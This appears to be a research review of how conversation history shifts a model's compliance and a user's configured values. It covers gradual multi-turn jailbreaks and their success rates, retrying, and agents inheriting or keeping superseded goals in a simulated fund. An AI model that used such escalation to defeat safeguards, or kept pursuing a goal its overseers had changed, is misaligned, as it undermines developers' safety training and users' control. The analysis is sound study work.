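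The studies differ in subject and scoring, so their numbers can't be compared directly. But their results probably point in opposite directions because the first requests were of different kinds. In the commitment condition, the easy request was a milder version of the hard one, whereas Jordan's models first gave a fact and were then asked for an opinion. A factual first answer may have made an opinion seem out of place. If so, agreeing to one request makes these models more likely to agree to the next only when both requests are of the same kind. The weekend requests are, since each gives time to work.

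Jordan used one template for all the requests and kept only those that Opus 5 refused at least once in four tries. Companies can also change eight of the nine models without notice. The results are therefore better evidence that an earlier exchange can raise or lower compliance than of how much it will change compliance with some other request.

### Direct, repeated and gradual requests

People who study attacks on models have compared gradual requests with other approaches more often than anyone else. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, and a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, compared three ways of making the same harmful requests: asking directly, rewording the request slightly after each refusal in the same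 conversation, and starting with safe, related topics and approaching the request gradually.

| Model | Direct | Repeated | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added 2 to 6 points and the gradual approach added 39 to 62. The repeated and gradual conversations were about the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference.

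A second experiment varied only the questions that came before the harmful one. Their harmfulness either rose steadily, stayed low or varied in random order, with the same number of turns each time. On Llama-3, the harmful question succeeded 82% of the time after the rising order, 46% after the low-harm questions and 48% after the random order. On Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 72%, 48% and 66%.

Li and colleagues describe the rising order as the strongest on all seven models, but it only tied for first place on the weaker ones. Repeated low questions did as well on both versions of Vicuna, an early open model, at 96% and 100%, and the random order also reached 100% on Mistral. A model that gives way under almost any approach can't show which approach is better. All the rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test questions per model, so a gap such as 74% against 66% on ChatGLM could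 easily be chance. The gap on Llama-3 is too large for that, but even there the low questions reached more than half the rate of the rising order without any escalation, so some of the effect comes from just having other questions first.

Vicuna dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. In one setting of a further experiment by Li and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 54% of items with GPT-4o but only 27% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash. That suggests better resistance, but without a success rate for direct requests, we can't tell whether the advantage of gradual requests has shrunk. The commitment study is more informative here. It found a rise on all three of its models, which are much newer than GPT-4o, but it used a single easy request rather than a gradual series.

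### The case that it is mostly retrying

A model's answers vary, so someone who keeps asking may get lucky. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 tries will succeed 64% of the time. A multi-turn attack often includes many tries, since the attacker can rephrase, go back or start again. So its high success rate might show only that the attacker tried more often.

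*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time within five turns but only 35% of the time in a single turn, and attributes the gain to gradual steering and the erosion of the model's defences. By the formula, at least one of five independent tries at 35% would succeed 88% of the time, so the result is what one would expect if each turn were just another independent try.

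*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides more support. It compared five multi-turn attacks, giving each the same number of turns, retries and starting strategies. Some attacks lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could also do about as well as more elaborate ways of generating variety. The paper concludes that a published success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker could do. The rate also depends on the judge, because judges differ on how much progress counts as success. Even under equal budgets, however, the way an attack wrote its messages accounted for most of the variation, so retrying is only part of the explanation.

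On GPT-4o, ten independent tries with a 12% chance each would succeed at least once about 72% of the time, almost exactly the 71% of the gradual approach. Matching the gradual approach on the other three models would take about 3, 8 and 11 independent tries. The repeated requests in Li and colleagues' experiment were far less effective than this. On GPT-4o, the whole series of repeats succeeded 18% of the time, about as often as one and a half independent tries would.

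But those repeats weren't independent, because each took place in a conversation that already contained a refusal. In Jordan's experiments, an earlier refusal often lowered the rate of compliance with the next request. Jordan also cites data from attack tests in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal, although part of that gap must arise because models refuse the worst requests first. The experiment therefore shows that gradual requests work better than repeating a refused request in the same conversation, but it doesn't compare them with the same number of direct requests in fresh conversations, as a test of the retry view would require.

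The formula's weakness is that it applies one *p* to every request. Suppose that a model complies with 5% of requests on average, but one request in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. Twenty fresh tries at each request would then succeed on about 10% of the requests, not the 64% that the formula predicts. Jordan's data suggest that real models are closer to this case, with most requests getting fairly consistent responses across new conversations. After a refusal, Jordan tried each prompt from the non-harmful and controversial sets four more times, each time in a new conversation. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts produced a mixture of refusals and answers.

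Two controlled results also count against retrying as the main explanation. On Llama-3, the random order had a success rate of 48% and the rising order 82%, although both had the same number of turns and drew on the same range of harmfulness. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, which covers models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 3, tested whether one model could talk another into harmful answers over several turns. When the persuader was DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it replies, only 4 of 900 outputs received the highest harm score, even though it also had the extra turns.

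Retrying probably explains a good part of the headline success rates, particularly where an attack could start again many times. It doesn't explain why the order of the questions mattered on Llama-3, or why some conversations with the same number of turns fail. The missing experiment would compare fresh direct requests with a gradual series, allow each approach the same number of messages to the model, and report the result for each request separately.

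### How the last request looks from inside the model

If the order matters, the earlier turns must change how the model processes the last one. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for that change in a model's internal activations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They first trained a small classifier to tell, from the activations alone, whether an answer belonged to a harmful or a harmless exchange. The classifier was right on more than 99% of the single exchanges it hadn't seen in training.

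They then took conversations in which a gradual attack had succeeded, kept the final, harmful answer fixed, and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received with it. When the model received only the last exchange, the classifier usually labelled much of the answer harmful. As the researchers restored earlier turns, that share tended to fall, often sharply with the first turn they added. The model represented the same answer as more benign when it came at the end of a gradual conversation. The researchers suggest that no single message contains enough explicit harm to trigger a refusal, and that by the last message the model has all the context it needs to answer but still represents the answer as harmless.

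This is consistent with the gradual approach working better, but the evidence is narrow. The detailed analysis covers five conversations, all successful attacks, and two versions of one small model, Llama-3-8B. The classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so the unfamiliar format may partly explain how it labels long conversations. The classifier also shows how the model represents a harmful answer, but not that this representation caused the model to give it.

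Bullwinkel and colleagues also passed the whole earlier conversation to the model as a single message from the user, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The classifier's results were nearly identical. In self-perception theory it matters that the person did the first favour themselves, but for this model it made almost no difference who had supposedly written the earlier replies. The effect must therefore have come from their content. Any effect an assistant's own concessions have as precedent need not involve anything like a self-image.

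### From a trained refusal to a user's profile

In almost all these experiments, the model starts out unwilling at least some of the time, and the researchers measure how often it complies. An assistant with the weekend profile rarely starts out unwilling. OpenAI's rules let a later request from the user override an earlier one, so if a user asked on the first day to have every Sunday planned as a working day, the assistant would probably do it. Small first requests can't do much to raise compliance that is already close to 100%.

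Small first requests could still change whether the assistant mentions the conflict before complying. If a user asked on the first day to give up all Sundays, the assistant might well point out that the profile puts rest and family at 9. After seven requests about work, the same request looks like the next item in a routine. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results make that plausible, but they concern harmful requests. A direct test would give the same profile to two copies of an assistant, ask one for the final arrangement at once, ask the other for it in eight steps, and count how often each mentions the conflict. The compliance rates that jailbreak researchers report would not show this difference.

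The user with the weekend requests also lacks an attacker's plan. Someone who stages a gradual jailbreak knows the last request before making the first, and arranges the others to lead up to it. This user's requests escalate in a similar way, but because of deadlines and clients' expectations. Detectors that look for a harmful goal behind a series of innocent messages would find none here.

The human findings apply more directly because the user and the manager who sends the messages are both people. A manager who first asks for one quick reply on a Saturday and later for the whole day is using the original foot-in-the-door technique. But the effect has proved too small and unreliable to blame the slide mainly on it. Jordan's results also suggest that assistants may not all respond alike, since the same sequence of requests had opposite effects on models from different companies, and even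 on two models from the same company.

Retrying matters most for users who ask the assistant to hold firm. Suppose a profile includes the rule "never plan work on a Sunday, even if I ask you to", but the assistant gives way 5% of the time. If the user asks on 20 Sundays, each time in a new conversation, and the tries are independent, there is a 64% chance that the assistant will plan work on at least one of them. Independence is more likely here than it was for the repeated requests to GPT-4o, because the new conversation doesn't include last week's refusal. One working Sunday is far from a reversal, and the user may be glad of it. But if the software saves the exception alongside the rule, the chance that the assistant gives way again may change.

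## How configured values fade when the user pulls the other way

Researchers can tell whether an assistant still weighs values as the user's profile specifies by measuring which value its replies favour and whether that changes during the conversation. Compliance rates can't show this if the assistant grants every request.

Liscio and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, did this when they compared steering by prompt with steering by activations.

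### Ten turns with a user who keeps pulling

In the study, two language models talked to each other. The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B, all open models that are small compared with today's leading ones. Gemma 4 31B played the user. Each conversation ran for ten turns and began with one of ten scenarios. Five scenarios set self-direction against security. In one of these, the user is considering leaving a stable job for a freer and less predictable one. The other five set universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, against power. In one of these, the user can spend a limited budget on their own department or on something that benefits the whole organisation.

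The user's first message was the same in every conversation about a given scenario. From the second message on, the simulated user could emphasise one value, the other or neither, and the researchers could steer the assistant towards either value or leave it unsteered. When the user emphasised one value and the researchers steered the assistant towards the other, the assistant was in the same position as one whose user has written a profile but now wants something else.

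The researchers steered the assistant by four methods:

- A written instruction in the system prompt, which is the closest to a profile.
- The same instruction with automatic reminders. After each reply, another model scored it from −2 to 2, with positive scores for the chosen value and negative ones for its opposite. A score of −1 added a mild written correction to the conversation, and −2 added a firmer one.
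- A fixed push on the model's activations, in the direction *a* with strength α.
- An adjustable push, with strength α′ = α σ(−*h*·*a*). Here *h* is the model's current activation, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The push almost vanishes when the activations already point towards the chosen value and approaches α when they point away from it.

In all, there were 570 combinations of model, scenario, method and direction, and the researchers ran each of them five times.

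The simulated user applied constant pressure in one direction, so the study does not test gradual escalation. Real users may also be less consistent or more persuasive than a simulated one.

### Putting a number on a value

To follow the assistant's values from turn to turn, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score for each of ten basic values. They trained it on about 67,000 short texts that already had value labels. After each reply they took the scores of the two competing values, put them on a common scale and subtracted one from the other:

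*A*ₜ = *z*(favoured value) − *z*(other value)

The favoured value is the model's baseline leaning, universalism or self-direction, so a positive *A*ₜ means that the reply at turn *t* is on that side. Two measures then summarise a conversation of *T* turns:

average alignment = (*A*₁ + … + *A*_T) / *T*

net drift = *A*_T − *A*₁

The probe is only moderately accurate. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, it scores the first higher 82% to 84% of the time. It is least accurate on power, and nobody checked its scores for these conversations against human judgment. Because *A*ₜ is a difference, a change in it doesn't show whether one value rose or the other fell.

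The probe also seems to respond to the subject of a reply, not only to its advice. In one published conversation, the user asks how to tell whether their savings are large enough to leave a job. Llama-3.1-70B suggests a reserve of six to twelve months' expenses and scores −0.50, on the side of security, although the reply never recommends staying. Some of the apparent shift in the direction the user pulls may therefore come from the assistant answering the question. Comparisons between conversations in which the user pulls the same way are safer because their subjects are similar.

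### A good average can hide a collapse

In one set of conversations, a written instruction told the assistant to favour self-direction while the user pulled towards security. Qwen3-14B's score started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. Its average over the ten turns is still positive, between 0.3 and 0.6, so by that measure the instruction prevailed, but the net drift of −1.96 shows the fall. Llama-3.1-70B declined more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

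Qwen scored 2.10 on the first reply, well above both Llama models, but scored the lowest of the three by the last turn. A test of the first reply alone would not have shown this change. The first reply is also the one people are most likely to check after writing a profile, and it may be the least representative.

The user's opposition explains only part of the fall in Qwen's score. The score still fell by 1.39 when the user pulled towards self-direction, as the instruction did, and by 0.87 when nobody pushed. Every conversation opened with a direct question, such as whether to take the new job, and Qwen's answer strongly favoured self-direction. Later messages went into details, which brought out milder replies. Opposition added about 0.6 to the drop seen when the user agreed with the instruction, so most of the fall would have happened anyway.

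### The model's own leaning

When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the result depended more on which value the model favoured at baseline than on whether the user or the steering supported it. There were 48 such cases, one for each combination of model, pair of values, steering method and direction. In 39 of them, the average alignment was on the side of the model's baseline leaning. The steering supported the favoured value in half of the cases and the user supported it in the other half, so the count would have been 24 if either the steering or the user had always prevailed.

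The leaning may break ties between the steering and the user rather than overpower both. The scores start on the favoured side, so if the steering and the user cancelled each other exactly, the score would stay positive and count as a win for the leaning. Liscio and colleagues found its clearest wins between self-direction and security, where the leaning was stronger.

The table below gives the net drift from a written instruction between the assistant's first and last replies. In every case, the user pulls against the instruction. A positive number means the assistant moved away from the instruction, and a negative number means it moved closer.

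| Model and values | Instruction for the favoured value | Instruction for the other value | Instruction for the other value, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, universalism or power | −0.77 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, universalism or power | −0.38 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, universalism or power | 0.84 | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B, self-direction or security | 1.96 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
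| Llama-3.1-8B, self-direction or security | −0.29 | 1.56 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, self-direction or security | 0.73 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 1.22 | 0.57 |

Without reminders, the assistant moved away from its instruction by 0.35 on average when the instruction agreed with the leaning and by 1.22 when it didn't. Conversations without any steering also moved towards the favoured value, by 0.24 on average. Correcting for that changes the averages to 0.59 and 0.98, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Individual results vary a lot, and Qwen shows the opposite pattern on self-direction and security because its first reply was unusually strong.

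Llama-3.1-8B stopped following its written instruction even when the user kept agreeing with it. When both the instruction and the user favoured power, the assistant's responses moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and by the seventh turn they favoured universalism, which nobody in the conversation had argued for.

One common explanation for why instructions fade is dilution: as the conversation grows, the instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found models drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation and proposed this decay of attention as a cause. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) adds that models give more weight to recent text than to distant instructions, so their replies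 increasingly return to the underlying model's generic habits.

Dilution can't fully explain the fading, though. Qwen's score collapsed after a single exchange, when there was hardly any conversation to dilute the instruction. In the Llama-3.1-8B conversations, the recent text supported the instruction, so giving that text more weight should have done no harm. A more plausible explanation is that the model's own leaning takes over as the instruction weakens.

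Suppose two people ask an assistant about money and work. One has written "put my independence before my security", and the other has written the opposite. Later, each starts to argue against their own instruction. These three models lean toward independence, which helps preserve the first person's profile. When the second person argues for independence, the models already lean that way, and only the written instruction opposes the change. The first profile is therefore likely to last longer, although both are equally clear and nothing on a settings page would show the difference.

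Liscio and colleagues didn't test rest and family against work. The nearest value in other research is *benevolence*, which means care for the people one is in regular contact with. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tried to steer ten models towards and away from benevolence and many other values, mostly in single replies. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 barely moved on benevolence even when the prompt described a person who strongly rejects it, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way. Developers have since replaced these models. If the successors resist as Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 did, a profile that puts work first would be easier to reverse than one that puts family first. However, putting work first is much milder than rejecting one's family, so models may resist it less.

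### Fluent drift and broken text

Written instructions fail without any obvious sign in the replies. Another model rated the coherence of the replies on a scale up to 100. With written instructions, both Llama models scored between 92 and 93 in every condition, as they did without steering, and Qwen stayed within about seven points of its usual level. The tenth reply reads as well as the first even if it favours the opposite value, so the user has to compare it with the profile to notice the change.

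Steering the activations held the chosen value better in several cases where the instruction went against the leaning, but it made some of the text visibly incoherent. Steering Qwen towards security cut its coherence from 83.5 to 25.0, even when the user agreed. In one conversation with Llama-3.1-70B, the fifth reply begins as sensible advice about financial risk and then repeats the words "lack of" over and over.

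This probably happens because the method adds the same push at every word, regardless of context, and a strong push can overwhelm the information that keeps the text coherent. Once a phrase starts to repeat, the repetition becomes part of the input for the next word and for every later turn. A stronger push doesn't necessarily shift alignment much further. Raising α from 4 to 5 on Llama-3.1-8B, again with a user who agreed, moved average alignment only from −0.33 to −0.35, while coherence fell from 28.5 to 11.6.

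Between self-direction and security, the text from all three models broke down when the researchers pushed against the model's existing leaning, as one might expect. But between universalism and power, the text from both Llama models broke down when the researchers pushed them towards universalism, the value they already favoured. The researchers do not settle on a reason.

The adjustable push delayed the breakdown but did not prevent it. It kept Llama-3.1-8B at 74.1 in conversations where the fixed push brought the model down to 28.5, but it raised Qwen only from 25.0 to 46.3. A model that repeats one phrase gets nearly the same value score at every turn, so unusable text can produce a flat line that looks like a stable value.

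The obvious failure is probably less dangerous to a user than the subtle one. Nobody follows advice that consists of "lack of", but a user could take weeks to notice that a well-written weekend plan no longer protects the family.

### Fading when nobody pulls

A value can fade even when nobody argues against it. Kim and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B a strong instruction for or against benevolence at the start of a conversation, then asked 100 questions from a values questionnaire that didn't argue for any position. They didn't mention the instruction again. They shuffled the questions and repeated the conversation 50 times for each condition, so that no particular order could explain the result. The effect of the instruction gradually weakened and the replies drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the instruction had been against benevolence.

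That small difference fits a leaning towards benevolence, but the drift towards neutral in both directions looks more like simple fading. The test covers only one value and two models. A questionnaire of unrelated questions is an odd conversation, but it is a fair approximation of what happens when a user writes a profile and then spends weeks asking about other things.

The subject of a conversation can matter as much as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models moved from their usual assistant character in long conversations with a simulated user who wasn't trying to jailbreak them. They moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware. The models had no system prompt, so the study measured changes in their default character, not in values set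 by a user. If a user's configured values behave similarly, they might hold through a month of calendar requests and then weaken in a single conversation about burnout.

*DIAL* (2026) takes the fading of instructions as a reason to apply them differently. It points out that an instruction given once tends to lose its effect as the conversation grows, and proposes a small add-on that applies the instruction afresh at every word. The method treats obedience as a quantity. Let π₀ be the model's probabilities for the next word without the instruction and π₁ its probabilities with it. The add-on learns to imitate the mixture

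π_α ∝ π₀^(1−α) · π₁^α

At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, at α = 1 it has its normal effect, and above 1 the add-on exaggerates it. Fading then means that α has dropped below 1 while the text of the instruction stays the same. The paper reports that the add-on had an advantage in multi-turn conversations, although training used only single replies. High α still made replies less coherent, much as a strong push on the activations does.

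An ordinary user can't install such an add-on. They can write a number into the profile, but that may not do much. *DIAL* also tested prompts that told the model to follow an instruction at a given level from 0 to 2, but these didn't give fine control, so a 9 in the profile may not give noticeably stronger protection than an 8.

### Whether drift levels off

If drift kept growing, every long conversation would eventually lose the profile. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it doesn't. They measured how differently a model and a reference model would continue the same conversation. The reference was GPT-4.1 with the original goal in front of it. If *q* is the tested model's probability for each possible next word *y* and *p* is the reference's, the gap at turn *t* is

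*D*ₜ = Σ *q*(*y*) log( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) )

which is zero when the two agree completely.

One of the two tasks resembles an incremental escalation. The model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The requests then moved away from these rules, starting with a slightly more conversational version, then a personal anecdote, and later stronger departures. *D* rose and fell over eight turns, with no overall increase.

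To estimate where it settles, the researchers fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* *D*ₜ

The change is zero at *D** = −*a*/*b*, which they take as the stable level. For Llama-3.1-70B they found *a* = 15.5 and *b* = −1.05, so *D** is about 14.8. They read the negative *b* as a sign of a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays.

The data are stronger evidence that *D* doesn't climb than that a force pulls it back to a stable level. If *D* scattered at random around a fixed average, with no such force, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and *b* would be near −1. Two of the four fits for the Llama models are close to that. The fit for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders has *b* = −2.44. Taken literally, this means every deviation from the stable level would change sign and grow by 44% at the next turn. *D* would then never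 settle, so the estimated stable level for that case isn't reliable.

A score can also level off at a low point. Qwen's score in the Delft conversations levelled off at the second turn, but by then it had lost most of its initial strength. The fortieth reply may be no worse than the tenth, but it is still weaker than the first.

The rules in the rewriting task were also easier to follow than a profile is in everyday use. The system prompt required the model to follow the rules on every turn and check each one before answering, and few people write their profiles that way. The conflict was also about tone and length, where models have weaker leanings than they do on security or power. The second task used realistic conversations with a shop or an airline, but the tested models played the customer. Its results therefore show how well a model sticks to a customer's goal, but little about an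 assistant's loyalty to a user.

### What reminders fix

In the shop and airline conversations, Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. The gap to the reference shrank by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In a published example of the rewriting task, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the word limit with replies of 170 and 160 words, then returned to 125 after a reminder. Reminders didn't help Llama-3.1-70B in that task, where its estimated stable level rose from 14.8 to 15.7, though with so few turns the rise may be noise.

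The Delft reminders had mixed results as well. They roughly halved the average drift away from an instruction that went against the leaning, from 1.22 to 0.57 (last column of the table), but did not reduce it for Qwen on universalism and power. When the user agreed with the instruction, the reminders cut Llama-3.1-8B's drift back towards universalism from 1.15 to 0.18. Its drift back towards self-direction fell only from 1.25 to 1.04, and Llama-3.1-70B did not improve. Liscio and colleagues conclude that reminders delay the problem without removing it.

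The scoring rule may partly explain why reminders reduced Qwen's fall on self-direction only from 1.96 to 1.67. A reply that weighs both values equally scores 0, and only a negative score triggers a reminder. An assistant can therefore go from firmly supporting the chosen value to treating it as one consideration among others without triggering a reminder. On the scale in the weekend example, such a rule would trigger no reminder from 9 down to the midpoint at 5, and the first would come at the declined lunch. A rule that compared each reply with the strength the user had asked for would trigger reminders earlier, but it would need a more precise score than a five-point rating.

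Even a perfect reminder would correct only the part of the departure that comes from the model. In the weekend example, the requests themselves lower the setting, and an assistant that could still see the 9 would receive the eighth request all the same. The Delft reminders told the assistant to bring the emphasis back to the chosen value while still answering the user's request directly. It can do both when the user asks about changing jobs, because an honest answer can lean either way, but a request like "plan every Sunday as a working day" leaves hardly any room to emphasize the chosen value.

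## How an assistant's earlier concessions become precedent

By the time the user in the weekend example asks for working Sundays, the assistant has agreed to seven smaller requests. If this all happens in one conversation, the model's input for the eighth reply includes the previous seven. A language model writes by predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a transcript with seven agreements is likely to continue with another. Each concession therefore becomes a *precedent*, evidence of how this assistant behaves that influences the model's next reply along with the profile.

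A concession is marked as an exception in the transcript only if the assistant wrote that it was one. Precedent can also protect a profile, because an assistant that has repeatedly found ways to save the weekend is likely to keep doing so.

### What models pick up from their own replies

The clearest evidence comes from a task unrelated to values. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so an old error in the total did not by itself make the new answer wrong.

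With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, even at the same number of turns. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were not better at handling histories that contained errors. Qwen3 thinking models, which reason before they answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

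Mistakes can also carry over from an assistant's earlier replies in ordinary conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined 729 replies that GPT-5.2 gave in 150 real users' conversations and found such errors in about 14% of them. The most common was "intent override", in which the model sticks to an assumption or structure from its earlier reply and misses the user's latest instruction. When the researchers retested 96 of the cases with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, none of the errors recurred.

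The experiment makes it unlikely that length alone caused the faults, but the result is less decisive than it looks. A model can't carry over code that is no longer in its input, so some of the cases had to disappear. Others might have disappeared if the researchers had generated the reply again with the original history.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the general point as an inequality. If *U* is everything the user has written and *A* the assistant's earlier replies, then on average

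*p*(correct | *U*, *A*) < *p*(correct | *U*)

when the user reveals a task bit by bit. An early misreading stays in the text and pulls the model back to it, even after the user has supplied enough information to correct it.

Moral dilemmas are a closer comparison, because values have no correct answer of this kind. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to rate their views on 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. They then showed each model its answer again, with an argument for a different position. When that position was at most two points away, the models moved roughly 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way, a significant drop in five of the eight models. In a separate test, the researchers planted a position and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. The position influenced models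 more when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

These results suggest how several small steps could move a model further than one large step. Suppose a model starts at 1, and each new argument is for a position two points beyond its latest answer. If it closes 40% of the gap each time, it moves 0.8 points per argument and reaches 5 after five arguments. A single argument for position 7 would move it by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. The example assumes that the model treats each new answer as its starting point, as an assistant with only a step check would. Wang and Koch tested single moves, not a series, so nobody has yet shown that the steps add up.

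### Beliefs before and after a long conversation

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned a model, had it talk or read at length, and then asked the same questions again to see whether its positions had changed. They measured stated belief by making the model choose between two opposing statements or rate its agreement from 0 to 100. They measured behaviour by asking what it would do, or by giving it a task and software tools, where each choice implied a position. For example, a model might say whether it supports veganism and then have to choose a restaurant. Another model judged which position the action reflected.

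In the debates, two models argued over one of 30 moral dilemmas or over whether to grant one of 30 requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. The researchers ran each one three times. In the reading condition, models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors and answered 51 questions about politics. The table gives the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

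| Model | Stated belief after debate | Behaviour after debate | Stated belief after reading | Behaviour after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

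When one side tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, the share of beliefs that changed rose to 72.7%. Some of the changes in all these figures must be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The noise was probably small for GPT-5's political beliefs, because only 1.7% of them changed after it researched a topic on the web.

The models' stated beliefs and actions often didn't change together. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often. After web research, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its actions but hardly any of its stated beliefs. In persuasion lasting from two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, but behaviour kept changing. If a user asks the assistant in the seventh week whether it still puts family first, it may therefore say yes while planning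 the calendar quite differently.

The debates don't isolate the effect of precedent, because the text contains the opponent's arguments as well as the model's own replies. The reading condition contains no concessions, yet positions still moved, generally in the direction of the text. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each question had no consistent effect, so the general framing of the text may matter more than particular facts. Grok 4 read the text only as part of its input, so a new conversation without it would begin from the old position. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the lead author, Jiayi Geng, incorrectly describes the model as "trained" on this material.

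Models don't always give way gradually. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) covers eight models that a simulated user pushed towards a particular answer up to three times. In 84% of the 2,453 cases where the model had adopted that answer by the end, it switched right after the first push. The first reply may set a precedent for the rest, or a model may give way on some questions and not on others, whatever it said before.

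### Agents that take over another agent's drift

The experiments on precedent that come closest to testing a value profile use *agents*, models that act through software tools over many steps. They build on *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), in which four models managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails arguing for the opposite goal, but none contained an order to switch goals.

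All four models drifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest drift, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift fell significantly when a few added sentences told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one completely.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its main one. Most agents drifted more afterwards when the temporary phase was longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, showing almost no drift even after 64 steps. Agents also had more trouble reversing earlier actions than taking new ones. They often bought the right stocks again but failed to sell the wrong ones.

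To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless unit of text. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the original instruction explained little of it. They then kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples, as expected if agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. But an agent that copies random strings can't buy any stocks, and it is scored as drifting for that reason alone. Most of the correlations with the original results also weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

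Newer models did much better under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without thinking. Over 30 steps of pressure to lower emissions, all of them kept pursuing profit with almost no drift. The prompt was more explicit than the original, which may have helped, but the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted with it.

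The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it strayed from its goal, and gave the whole history to a newer model to continue for another ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, which had shown no drift of their own, generally continued the drift and increased it. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the history also contained a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

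A model can also keep pursuing an earlier goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions for the next ten. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. With thinking, Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

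Part of this inherited drift may come from the portfolio, not the transcript. The researchers calculated drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*

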